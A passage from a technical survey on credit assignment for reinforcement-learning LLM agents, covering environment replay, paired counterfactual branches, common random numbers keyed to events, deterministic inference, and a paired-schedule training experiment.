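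One way to restore both files and memory is to copy the original files and repeat every earlier action, which took 14.2 seconds per restore in one set of measurements. Two systems that save the whole virtual machine took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds. DeltaBox saves only what changed since the previous checkpoint, typically about 12% of memory and 0.005% of the files, and restores a state in 1.86 milliseconds.

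*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to save memory by forbidding the agent to leave programs running in the background, so everything that persists from one turn to the next is on disk. After each turn, the system saves the agent's context and whatever changed on disk. In training, a group of eight consists of two rollouts from the start and, for each of them, three branches from a saved point.

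Liu and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion parameters this way, and it scored an average of 13.9 points higher on three coding benchmarks than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. Each training step also took 39.5% less time. We can't attribute the whole gain to replay, because their method also used feedback from the tests to help choose where to branch, and ordinary GRPO had no such guidance. Ordinary GRPO also left the model below its starting score on two of the three benchmarks, which widened the gap.

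Browsers are harder to restore. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes checkpoints that include the browser's memory, but restoring them requires closing open network connections. To check a restoration, the system compares what the agent sees and how the task is graded before and after. The paper warns that passing these checks doesn't prove the two states are equivalent when outside services or delayed events are involved.

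Even a perfect copy of the files and data may leave out the environment's next random draw. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using 24 saved states of a benchmark with artificial tool failures. A fixed script chose the actions, so the agent contributed no randomness. The restored snapshots had the same digital fingerprints as the originals, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

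The snapshots had not recorded how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all 24 continuations matched at both failure rates. Comparing restored copies with each other would have missed the problem, because five copies started from the same seed agreed in every state. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the grades never differed.

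Whether such a mismatch matters depends on the purpose. Reproducing an exact failure requires the same random draws. Averaging over luck requires fresh ones, so the five identically seeded copies count as only one sample of the environment. Replays also can't average out bad luck from before the save. If a server went down before then, every continuation starts with it down.

The language model also has a state, because it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens as it generates text. Feeding the same text back in makes the model recompute these results with slightly different rounding. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on maths problems by estimating the credit of individual tokens where the model had been close to choosing differently. A token's credit is the difference in success rate between continuing with that token and continuing with the next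 most likely one.

In the main experiment, Matteson classified each estimate as positive, negative or zero. Recomputing from text changed the classification in 33.8% of the cases that counted, but repeating the measurement from the stored results, with identical requests and seeds, also changed it in 15.1%. Most changes were to or from zero, and there was no detectable bias on average. It is therefore fairly safe to rely on averages over many tokens, but not on lists of "critical tokens". Using software whose rounding doesn't depend on how the server groups requests removed every disagreement.

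These failures are easy to overlook, so the replay itself needs testing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) first replays complete rollouts and checks that they get the benchmark's original grades. One set of tasks, on airline customer service, failed this check, and the paper reports no replay results for it.

### What paired branches can identify

Suppose the replay does restore everything that affects the outcome. Zhang's survey states exactly what a comparison of two branches then measures. Let $z$ be the complete state before a decision, $a$ the action the agent took, and $q$ a stated rule for drawing an alternative action $a'$. The effect of the action is

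$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid z,\,a'\sim q].$$

The first proposition is that the average difference between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of this effect, averaged over the states and actions sampled. This requires that both branches start from the same state, that both actions are possible there, and that both branches use the same policy, time limit, grader and rules for drawing randomness after the decision. The proof is that each branch's reward has the right expected value, and the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values. The branches may share their random draws or use separate ones, which affects the variance of the estimate but not its expected value.

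The answer depends on which alternative the action is compared with and which policy acts afterwards. An action may look good against a random alternative but bad against the best one, and it may help a weak policy but make no difference to a strong one. If the alternative comes from the agent's own policy, averaging $\Delta$ over the hidden states compatible with the agent's history gives the advantage $A(h,a)$ used in the policy gradient.

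The second proposition states that, without a replay or further assumptions, someone with only text logs may be unable to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. The survey proves this with an example in which a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The action always equals the hidden variable, the recorded text is always the same, and the reward is always 1.

To make this concrete, imagine a browsing agent that sees screenshots, while the log records only text. Half the time the page shows a banner. The agent clicks "Export" when it sees the banner and "Download" when it doesn't, and it always succeeds. Here are two worlds that would produce exactly these logs:

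| | Banner: Export | Banner: Download | No banner: Export | No banner: Download | Average effect of Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent ever try it? | Yes | No | No | Yes | |
| Reward in world A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +½ |
| Reward in world B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

In world A, Export always works and Download fails when there is a banner. Replacing Download with Export gains 1 when there is a banner and 0 when there isn't, for an average of +½. In world B, Download always works and Export fails when there is no banner, so the same replacement averages −½. The two worlds differ only in the outcomes of actions the agent never tries, which are clicking Download with a banner and Export without one. More log entries would not distinguish the worlds, but restoring one page with a banner and clicking Download would.

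The example depends on the agent seeing something that the log leaves out. If the log contains the agent's entire input, the action is a random draw given that input, and hidden circumstances can affect the action only through that input. Comparing rollouts with identical histories would then be fair, provided the agent sometimes takes each action. But in a long task, two rollouts rarely have identical histories beyond the first few turns.

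### How well replayed estimates agree

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Haiyue Zhang tested this in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The audit took four turns from each of 43 recorded rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter model, or 172 turns. At each turn, it compared the original action with four alternatives by running 16 continuations of each. It then repeated the measurement with new random seeds, which gave two separate banks with a total of 27,520 continuations.

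Each bank gives every turn an estimated effect, which is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. The table compares estimates from the first bank, at different numbers of continuations per action, with those from the full second bank. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of estimates follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the turns.

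| Continuations per action in first bank | Pearson | Spearman | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

With 16 continuations, the two banks' estimates agreed fairly well in size (Pearson 0.736, 95% interval 0.554 to 0.835) but poorly in order (Spearman 0.330, 0.134 to 0.517). This is probably because a few turns had large effects, which appeared in both banks and dominate the Pearson correlation. Most of the other estimates were so close to zero that small errors could change their order.

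Agreement was better within individual rollouts. Of the 258 pairs of turns from the same rollout, 108 were tied in at least one bank, and 103 of the remaining 150 had the same order across banks. Replay may therefore be more reliable for finding the more important of two turns in one rollout than for ranking turns from different tasks.

Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero, two positive and one negative. The other 169 actions may still have made a difference, because the intervals were deliberately cautious, with a median width of 0.589. An earlier measurement with three continuations per action had given an effect of exactly zero for 105 of the turns. The larger second bank gave a non-zero effect for 31 of those, although none was clearly different from zero.

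The audit also tested whether credit scores help to recover from failure. For each of 30 failed rollouts, it used a score to choose one of the four turns, then chose the alternative action that had succeeded most often there in the first bank. It measured how well that action worked in the second bank, because the best of several noisy results usually overstates the true success rate. If four alternatives each have a true success rate of 5%, the highest rate observed among them, with 16 continuations each, will average about 11%.

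When the score was the model's own confidence in its action, the chosen alternatives succeeded 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the original actions at the same turns, a gain of 8.5 points (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). But picking the turn at random and choosing the alternative in the same way gave a success rate of 6.9%. The 3.3-point difference between the two methods had an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so the evidence supports changing the action but not using the score to decide which turn to change.

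A score based on how likely the action looked in hindsight gave the same two gains, mostly because it picked the same turns. Zhang then repeated the recovery test with new continuations and many more turns to choose from. Choosing the alternative by its replay results added only 0.8 points over taking the first one listed, compared with 7.5 points before, and the smaller gain was not clearly different from zero. In a separate training test of six updates, adding hindsight information to the credit scores made no consistent difference, but only 7 of the 96 groups had mixed rewards, so there was little to learn from.

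The two banks used 28 hours on an A100 graphics processor and 82 million generated tokens, or about 477,000 per turn, with a small model in a simple text environment. With rollouts as long as those of Cui and colleagues' agent, 160 continuations from the halfway point would take roughly 15 million tokens for a single turn.

### Why a failed run must be rerun unchanged

Much of the interest in replay comes from debugging. A developer finds a failed run, changes one step, reruns the rest and sees it succeed. This success doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, because the rerun also had different luck.

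Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time. If we pick one of its failures, make a change that has no effect, and allow three attempts, there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one will succeed. To credit the change for a success, we have to know how often the run would have succeeded without it.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, ran this control on 536 failed runs from three systems in which several language-model agents cooperate on web tasks. Restarting the task, with up to three attempts, "repaired" 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its mistake repaired 4.3%, and giving it feedback from a separate critic repaired 3.7%. Without the restarts for comparison, both kinds of feedback would have looked mildly useful.

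Some successes also depended on luck. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three more times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. In another case, a restart passed by answering that 30% of New Year's Eves in Chicago had been snowy, although the system had found none of the weather records it needed and admitted that it was relying on general patterns.

Their own method records every response from the models and tools, then feeds these back to rebuild the run up to a suspicious step. There it adds an instruction aimed at the suspected problem and continues live. One such attempt per failure repaired 20.2% of the failures, while intervening at a random step without this guidance repaired 3.7%. This is good evidence that the complete method does more than give the agent another chance to get lucky. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of step and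 how much from the added instruction. Separating the two would require continuing from the same suspicious step without the instruction.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control matters for assigning blame. A language model proposes three replacements for each step of a failed run, and the method counts a step as responsible if any replacement turns the failure into a success. When the continuation is random, this rule will blame harmless steps. If the run would succeed 20% of the time from some step anyway, the probability that at least one of three irrelevant changes there is followed by success is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

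Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failures. They set the repair rate of their single-attempt baseline to zero by definition, but Luan and colleagues' restarts show that it is usually above zero. On three of the four benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues also used a model to predict the outcome of the changed run instead of executing the run. Such a prediction may be useful, but it doesn't satisfy the conditions of the first proposition.

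Another reason for caution is that, on the school maths problems, CausalFlow's repairs mostly made up for errors introduced by the structured format it requires. The format lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for randomness more fully. Its system can change a step in five ways: draw the action again from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model. It then runs the agent forward many times and reports how the distribution of outcomes shifts, with confidence intervals.

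The basic test redraws the action at step $k$ while keeping all earlier steps as they were. Shah points out that redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to have caused the failure. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. It wrongly decides to refund half the time, and the later steps always follow from that decision. Redrawing the lookup prevents the bad refund in half of the runs, but only because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing the decision itself prevents the bad refund equally often, and redrawing the later steps never prevents it.

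Shah therefore blames the last step whose effect is clearly different from zero, called the point of commitment. In the example, this correctly picks out the decision. But the rule finds the last chance to rescue a run, which may not be where the agent made its worst mistake. If an early error cuts the chance of success from 90% to 10% and a later step cuts it to zero, enough replays will move the blame to the later step.

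Shah tested the system on artificial processes with known causes. In a three-step process where the middle step decided the outcome, the rule found that step, and redrawing the final step had no significant effect. In another process, which ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong, testing one step at a time overcounted their effects. Using Shapley values to divide credit among the steps gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0. The total was 0.909, compared with a true value of 0.91.

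These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known and the replay is exact, but not how well the system would work with real agents. Shah designed the system to report how often a replay reproduces the agent's original actions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper doesn't give this rate.

Unreliable tools can also distort the measured effect of a decision. The refund agent that never retries, for example, can only start by calling a tool that fails 30% of the time. If the call fails and that step is redrawn, the agent makes the same call, which succeeds 70% of the time. Shah compares this result with the original failed run, so the call appears to have a large effect even though the agent did nothing differently. Repeating the original action, as the ALFWorld audit did, would also give 70% and reduce the apparent effect to zero. Shah's demonstrations used simulated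 tools with reproducible results, so this error couldn't appear in them.

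## Giving compared runs the same environment randomness

Repeating runs averages out luck, but slowly. A trainer that controls the environment's random draws can also give the same draws to all the rollouts it compares. If the refund tool fails on the first call in every rollout of a group, and one rollout earns 1 while another earns 0, the difference must come from how the agent responded to the failure.

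Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. If two alternatives earn rewards $X$ and $Y$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

With separate draws, the covariance between the two rewards is zero. With shared draws, luck usually moves both rewards in the same direction, so the covariance is positive and the difference between them varies less. Each alternative still faces the same odds, so the average difference doesn't change.

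### A technique from simulation

Sakib traces common random numbers to a 1953 paper on simulation by Kahn and Marshall. Ng and Jordan used them to search for good policies in *PEGASUS* (2013, first presented in 2000). Their simulator takes random numbers as input instead of generating them. The search draws a set of random number sequences, called scenarios, and reuses them for every policy. Each policy then has a fixed score, so an ordinary optimiser can look for the policy with the highest score.

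The search may find a policy that does well only in those scenarios. Ng and Jordan proved that, for environments with two actions, a moderate number of scenarios is enough to make the scores of all policies accurate at once. The number needed grows with the complexity of the set of policies, but not with the number of states in the environment.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) applied the technique to single decisions. Its "vine" method returns to states that the policy has visited, tries several actions from each, and continues every branch with the same sequence of random numbers. Like any replay method, it requires an environment that the trainer can reset.

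Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison much more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the policy's objective. If both outcomes have the same variance, a correlation of 0.9 means that paired runs need only a tenth as many runs as independent ones for the same precision. With one objective, the estimated effect on wealth inequality had a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing, and −0.097 to +0.018 when it treated the same 44 runs as independent.

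Shared draws can also make a comparison noisier. Suppose exactly one of two servers is up at any time, each with probability ½, and we compare a request to one with a request to the other. A successful request earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0. Under separate draws, the difference in reward has variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Under shared draws, one request always succeeds and the other always fails, so the difference is always +1 or −1 and its variance is 1.

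### Why reusing a seed is not enough

Two runs can share random draws by starting from the same seed. The seed determines a fixed list of random numbers, and the program takes the next one whenever it needs a draw. Both runs therefore get the same list, but they use each number for the same purpose only while they behave the same way.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated epidemic. In one run, the program uses the first random number to infect person 1, the second to set that person's incubation period, and the third to determine whether person 2 catches the disease. In the other run, person 1 is vaccinated and stays healthy, so the program draws no incubation period and uses the second number for person 2 instead of the third. The vaccine has changed person 2's luck, although nothing in the model connects the two people.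 Even a placebo would do this if the program drew a number to check whether it had worked.

Rollouts of language-model agents get out of step in the same way. Suppose two rollouts take their random numbers in order from the same list, which begins 0.62, 0.85, 0.11, 0.47, and a tool call fails if its number is below 0.3. Rollout 1 looks up the customer before the order, while rollout 2 goes straight to the order.

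| Number | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Looks up customer: works | Looks up order: works |
| 0.85 | Looks up order: works | Refunds order: works |
| 0.11 | Refunds order: fails, gives up | Already finished |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |

The refund fails in only one of the rollouts, despite the shared seed. Training on this pair would discourage the harmless step of looking up the customer. Buffalo and colleagues point out that once the draws no longer match, the covariance may disappear or become negative.

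### Keying each draw to an event

The remedy is to attach random numbers to events instead of to positions in a list. It works as follows:

1. The trainer picks one schedule seed for the whole group.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the environment forms a key that identifies the event. In Sakib's experiment, the key consists of the tool, the record it acts on, and how many times this request has occurred in the rollout.
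3. A hash function turns the seed and the key into a number between 0 and 1. The same inputs always give the same number, and different inputs give numbers that behave like independent draws.
4. The environment compares the number with the failure probability.

Here are the same two rollouts with event keys, using the same four numbers.

| Event | Number | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
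| Look up customer 7, first time | 0.62 | Works | Not called |
| Look up order 1001, first time | 0.85 | Works | Works |
| Refund order 1001, first time | 0.11 | Fails | Fails |
| Refund order 1001, second time | 0.47 | Gives up | Works |
| Reward | | 0 | 1 |

Now the refund fails in both rollouts, and their rewards differ because the agent retried in only one of them. Looking up the customer uses its own random number and doesn't affect any other draw.

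According to Buffalo and colleagues, deciding what counts as the same event is a modelling choice that no program can make. A key with too little detail gives separate events the same random number. Without the repeat count, for example, a retry would get the same number as the first attempt, so a passing fault would become permanent. A key should also leave out irrelevant history, such as the number of calls so far. Sakib excludes free text, so rewording the reason for a refund doesn't change whether the call fails.

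Sakib's first version keyed faults by the position of the call. The measured luck share was only 0.03, but that version had other defects, such as diagnostic tasks with saturated success rates, so we can't attribute the low share to the keys alone. Two rounds of changes followed before the final experiment.

A poorly chosen key can easily undo the pairing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a paired comparison of several methods under matched faults, but the seed for each fault depends on the step number and the method. As described, two methods get different faults on the same task, and only the fault probabilities are the same. *CostBench* (2025) uses a safer key for tool costs. It hashes a global seed, the query and the tool's name, so a tool's cost doesn't depend on when the agent calls it.

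Two rollouts with the same random draws can still get different results from the same call, for example if one has already triggered a rate limit or changed an order. These differences come from the agent's earlier actions, so they belong in the comparison.

### The effect on reward differences

Paired rollouts are rollouts of one task that share an environment schedule, while the agent's own sampling stays independent. As before, let $\sigma_S^2$ be the part of the reward variance that the schedule explains and $\sigma_R^2$ the rest. For two rollouts with separate schedules, the variances add:

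$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1-R_2)=2(\sigma_S^2+\sigma_R^2).$$

With a shared schedule $\omega$, the two rewards are independent once we know $\omega$. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the average reward from one schedule to another, which is $\sigma_S^2$. Subtracting it twice gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1-R_2)=2(\sigma_S^2+\sigma_R^2)-2\sigma_S^2=2\sigma_R^2.$$

In the refund task with an agent that retries half the time, $\sigma_S^2$ is 0.0525 and $\sigma_R^2$ is 0.075. Pairing lowers the variance of a reward difference from 0.255 to 0.15, a 41% reduction that equals the luck share. Without pairing, we would need 1.7 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

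Here both rollouts come from the same policy, so their covariance is a variance and can't be negative, unlike in the example with two servers. But pairing doesn't help when the luck share is zero, as with an agent that picks its lottery number at random.

Pairing makes a success rate harder to measure, because every rollout in the group has the same luck. In the refund task, eight paired rollouts measure the overall success rate only as precisely as two independent ones.

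Sharing the randomness doesn't change the expected policy gradient if the trainer subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Given the schedule, the other rollouts' rewards are independent of the actions in this one, so their average is still a valid baseline. If the trainer does divide by the standard deviation, the expected updates are no longer exactly equal, although they were 0.392 and 0.391 in the small example Sakib calculated.

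### Why the gradient can still become noisier

The trainer multiplies reward differences by the rollouts' scores, and the product can vary more even when the differences vary less. Sakib derives an exact condition for a grader that fails correct rollouts with probability $q$ and never passes incorrect ones.

Let $r_i$ be the true reward of rollout $i$, $S_i$ the sum of its actions' scores, and $\bar S$ the average of these sums over the $G$ rollouts in the group. With a reliable grader and mean-centred advantages, the group's gradient is

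$$g=\sum_i u_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad u_i=\frac{r_i}{G}\,(S_i-\bar S).$$

Each successful rollout contributes one term. If the rollouts have separate schedules, each grading error removes one term. If they share a schedule, an error removes all the terms at once. Writing $V$ for the variance of the gradient, summed over all parameters, Sakib finds

$$V_{\text{paired}}-V_{\text{separate}}=q(1-q)\Big[\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2-\mathbb{E}\sum_i\|u_i\|^2\Big].$$

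The first quantity in the brackets is the squared length of the sum, and the second is the total of the squared lengths of its terms. Pairing therefore lowers the variance exactly when the terms partly cancel on average. The terms cancel completely if all the rollouts are correct, so a shared error does no harm in that case. If the terms point the same way, the sum is long, and losing all of it in 10% of groups adds a lot of variance.

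The terms in Sakib's counterexample have the same sign. It uses the one-parameter policy from the earlier baseline example, which picks a good or a bad action with probability ½ and has scores of +0.5 and −0.5. In a group of eight with four successes and $q=0.1$, each success contributes 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. A shared error turns 0.25 into 0, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25² = 0.0056. Separate errors each remove 0.0625, so the variance is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0625² = 0.0014.

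Averaged over all possible groups of eight, and including the variation in the agent's choices, pairing raises the gradient variance 2.2-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. Over the same groups, it lowers the variance of a reward difference by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.45.

Tool faults can have the same effect. Suppose training adjusts only the refund agent's chance of retrying, using groups of eight rollouts. Pairing then raises the gradient variance from 0.0023 to 0.0106, because in 70% of paired groups the tool works and there is nothing to learn, while in the other 30% all eight rollouts include the decision whether to retry and the gradient is large.

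A real agent also makes many choices that don't affect the outcome. The gradient for such a choice is pure noise, and its variance is proportional to the variance of the reward differences, so pairing reduces it by 41% in the refund task. Suppose each of these choices has two equally likely options and its own parameter. With six of them in each rollout, pairing already lowers total gradient variance slightly, and with 50 it lowers it by 36%. Pairing should therefore help most in long rollouts full of what Pernot and Retault call routine turns. However, a language model's choices share parameters, so the effect on a particular agent has to be measured.

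### Sakib's experiment

Sakib tested pairing in September 2026 on Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, in a simulated back office. The agent has thirteen tools for actions such as finding customers, changing addresses, cancelling orders, issuing refunds and scheduling shipments. Each task combines one to three customer requests, and the agent may make at most 21 tool calls. The grader compares every field of the final database with the correct result.

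One condition added tool faults, and the other added grading errors. In the first, each eligible call had a 25% chance of a fault, and about three quarters of rollouts had at least one. Nearly half of the faults were temporary failures that a retry could fix. The others were rate limits, outages that lasted for the rest of the rollout, out-of-date results and truncated lists. In the second condition, the tools worked normally, but the grader marked 10% of correct rollouts as failed.

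For each condition, Sakib trained three agents with paired schedules and three with independent ones. Each run had 100 updates, each using 24 groups of eight rollouts, for a total of 19,200 rollouts. Two more agents, trained without noise, served as a reference.

Sakib registered the hypotheses and pass criteria in advance, although the paper discloses that one of the paired runs had already finished. The main criterion concerned learning speed, measured as the average true success rate over six evaluations during training. For each condition, pairing had to raise this average by at least 0.03, with an improvement for all three seeds.

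Sakib measured the luck shares given earlier (0.33–0.38 before training) by running the agent under tool faults on 16 tasks, with eight schedules per task and eight rollouts per schedule. Sakib chose the mix of faults to produce a noticeable luck share, so these values don't show what is typical of real tools.

Sakib took eight versions of the model, saved at different points in two of the paired runs with tool faults, and compared the gradient variance of the two designs on the same pool of rollouts. Pairing lowered the variance in all eight, by 40–63% under tool faults and 21–30% under grading errors. In the condition derived above, the first quantity was 0.19–0.27 times the second, so these models were far from the counterexample. The measurements used mean-centred advantages, whereas training also divided by the standard deviation. With an estimator closer to the one used in training,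 pairing lowered the variance in 15 of 16 comparisons and raised it by 4% in the other. Sakib gives no uncertainty intervals for these reductions.

The effect on learning was much less clear. These are the results under tool faults:

| Seed | Average during training, paired | Average during training, independent | Final success, paired | Final success, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.641 | 0.587 | 65.4% | 61.4% |
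| 1 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.567 | 71.0% | 60.8% |
| Mean | 0.629 | 0.592 | 66.8% | 61.8% |

The paired agents finished ahead on every seed, by 5.1 percentage points on average. The average gain in learning speed, 0.037, was large enough, but the result missed the registered criterion because the gain was slightly negative on seed 1. The 95% interval for the average gain, −0.004 to 0.078, also includes zero.

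Under grading errors, learning speed with and without pairing differed by 0.003 (−0.029 to 0.033), which also did not meet the criterion. Final success rates were 89.4% with pairing and 88.0% without.

A secondary test made the first attempt at every database change fail. In the middle of training, agents trained with paired tool faults did 5.4 points better on this test, which met the test's registered criterion. But the interval, −1.0 to 12.2, included zero, and by the end of training seed 1 did 9.5 points worse with pairing.

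Three seeds are too few to determine the effect of pairing. When Sakib repeated one paired run on a different type of processor, with the same seed, tasks and schedules, its average success during training was 0.902 instead of 0.852. That difference is larger than the average effect of pairing in either condition.

Seed 1 also shows that less noisy gradients don't always lead to faster learning. Pairing cut the gradient variance by at least 40% in each of the six measured models from that seed's paired run, yet the run learned no faster than its independent counterpart. The experiment is good evidence that pairing reduces gradient noise for this agent, but only weak evidence that it improves the agent.

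### What pairing costs

Rollouts with the same environment randomness are more likely to earn the same reward, and the agent learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Under tool faults, 52–54% of the paired groups had equal rewards, compared with about 13% of the independent groups.

Some of those lost differences were of little use for training. In the refund task, the tool works for every rollout in 70% of schedules, so about 70% of paired groups of eight would have equal rewards, compared with 27% of independent groups. An independent group may have mixed rewards because the tool failed in only one rollout, but comparing that rollout with seven that never faced the failure is a noisy way to learn about retrying.

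Pairing can also hide useful differences between rollouts. If a schedule is so hard that all eight rollouts fail, the trainer can't tell a nearly successful approach from a hopeless one. Under grading errors, about 60% of paired groups had equal rewards, compared with 24% of independent ones, mostly because pairing removes false differences among correct rollouts. For tool faults, it is unclear from Sakib's counts how many of the lost differences would have been informative.

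The loss matters more for trainers who discard groups with equal rewards and sample replacements, as Cui and colleagues do. At Sakib's rates, these trainers would need to sample about 136 paired groups to collect 64 mixed ones, but only about 74 independent groups. Sakib didn't replace groups with equal rewards, so the experiment compared the designs at the same number of rollouts.

With 24 groups of eight, the agent also sees only 24 schedules per update instead of 192, which might leave it less prepared for unfamiliar faults. Sakib tested this with two types of fault that never appeared in training. The paired agents succeeded 79.5% of the time and the independent ones 77.2%, so there was no sign of harm for those two types.

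### What a trainer can seed

Pairing runs requires control over the environment's random draws, and simulators offer the most control. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, has ten simulated websites with fixed seeds, so the same actions always produce the same pages and grade. But setting a seed at the start of a run may not make the run fully repeatable. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) seeds the household tasks of ALFWorld and the shopping tasks of WebShop, but doesn't claim exact repeatability, because parts of the system run at the same time and may finish in a different order.

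Saving and restoring an environment isn't enough to reproduce its randomness either. Ng and Jordan note that a physical system with resets doesn't readily provide control over its random numbers. The same is true of a sandbox that downloads packages from the internet, because a snapshot can't control the next network delay.

Even when the tools are real, a trainer can add faults on a shared schedule. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers. For each call, it uses seeded randomness to decide whether to pass on the server's response unchanged, alter it, or interfere with its timing. Neither the agent nor the servers need modification. The program controls only the faults it adds, so a genuine server timeout can still affect only one rollout.

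Recordings can replace live web pages. *Weblica* (2026) records the traffic between a browser and a website, then answers later requests from the recording. Matching requests exactly would often fail because timestamps and session codes change between visits, so the system generates rules for ignoring them. It keeps only recordings in which an agent could finish the task offline, which left 15,600 environments.

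A recording contains only what someone visited. *TimeWarp* (2026) rejects Wayback Machine snapshots as a test for agents because pages missing from the archive produce errors. In training, such errors would penalise an agent for taking a sensible route that the recording missed. Sharing the recording across a group doesn't help, because only the rollouts that take the unrecorded route get the error.

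Rebuilding the site avoids much of this problem. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automatically reconstructed 244 working, resettable websites from real ones, with 12,984 tasks. *MintAct* (2026) used thousands of synthetic sites for reinforcement learning, all served locally to avoid network delays and bot checks. A rebuilt site may still behave differently from the original.

On a live site, a trainer can't choose which request will time out or which visitor will get a CAPTCHA. Running the rollouts at the same time gives them roughly the same version of the site, but each rollout still has its own delays and errors.

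### Can language models be made repeatable?

When the environment includes a language model, such as a simulated customer, the model's output is another source of randomness. Many services accept a seed, but setting one may not make the output repeatable. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports that its provider gave varying results even with a fixed seed. According to Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), the main reason is that the number of requests a server processes together changes with demand. This changes how the server rounds its calculations.

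Engineers can prevent this by making the order of the arithmetic independent of the other requests, but this reduces speed. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed repeatable output could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower code. It proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it with a fixed order of arithmetic, and redoing any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of each batch, and reports 15–324% higher throughput than the earlier approach.

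By November 2026, the slowdown from making servers' output repeatable had fallen considerably. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that servers can keep most of their fast code if the version they run doesn't depend on the current batch. Their system took 1.04–1.17 times as long per token as standard servers, while the servers' built-in repeatable modes took 1.67–10.3 times as long. For each of three models, it reproduced all 512 sampled answers to maths problems exactly, even when other requests in the batch changed. Throughput in that test was 84–92% of normal.

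The guarantee holds only for the same model, hardware arrangement and settings. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses one of these limits with a method that gives the same output however many processors share the model. Xin and colleagues haven't yet tested reinforcement learning with agents but plan to do so next.

Exact repeatability is useful for replaying a rollout, but pairing doesn't require the agent to be repeatable, since its sampling should differ between rollouts anyway. Making a simulated user repeatable solves only part of the problem. The simulator then gives the same reply to the same conversation, but the agent soon asks different questions in the two rollouts, or asks the same question in different words. The user's replies then diverge, and no key can match the words in one reply to those in the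 other.

A trainer can still share the customer's instructions, the facts the customer knows, and planned events, such as the customer forgetting an order number, across rollouts. The fixed list of answers that Chen and colleagues give their simulated users makes this easier. But the simulator's mistakes can differ between rollouts, and the reward often doesn't reveal them. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scored simulated users separately from agents and found that in nearly a quarter of successful conversations, the simulated user had broken its instructions.

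## Judging an action in light of what the environment did

When rollouts share a schedule, the trainer removes luck by comparing them with each other. It can also remove luck from a single rollout by changing the baseline. An ordinary baseline is the reward expected before the agent acts. The alternative is the reward expected given what the environment did, including its random draws after the action.

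Mesnard and colleagues give the example of a girl who has just moved to a new city and plays soccer with children she has never met. She makes some mistakes, but a teammate turns out to be very strong and scores the winning goal. Before the game, she could only guess that her team had a 50% chance of winning. If the win is judged against that guess, it counts in favour of everything she did, including her mistakes. But her team's chance of winning with such a strong teammate was close to 100%, and if the win is judged against that figure, she gets almost no credit for it. The second comparison is fair because her play had no effect on how good the teammate was.

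### Adding the environment's draws to the baseline

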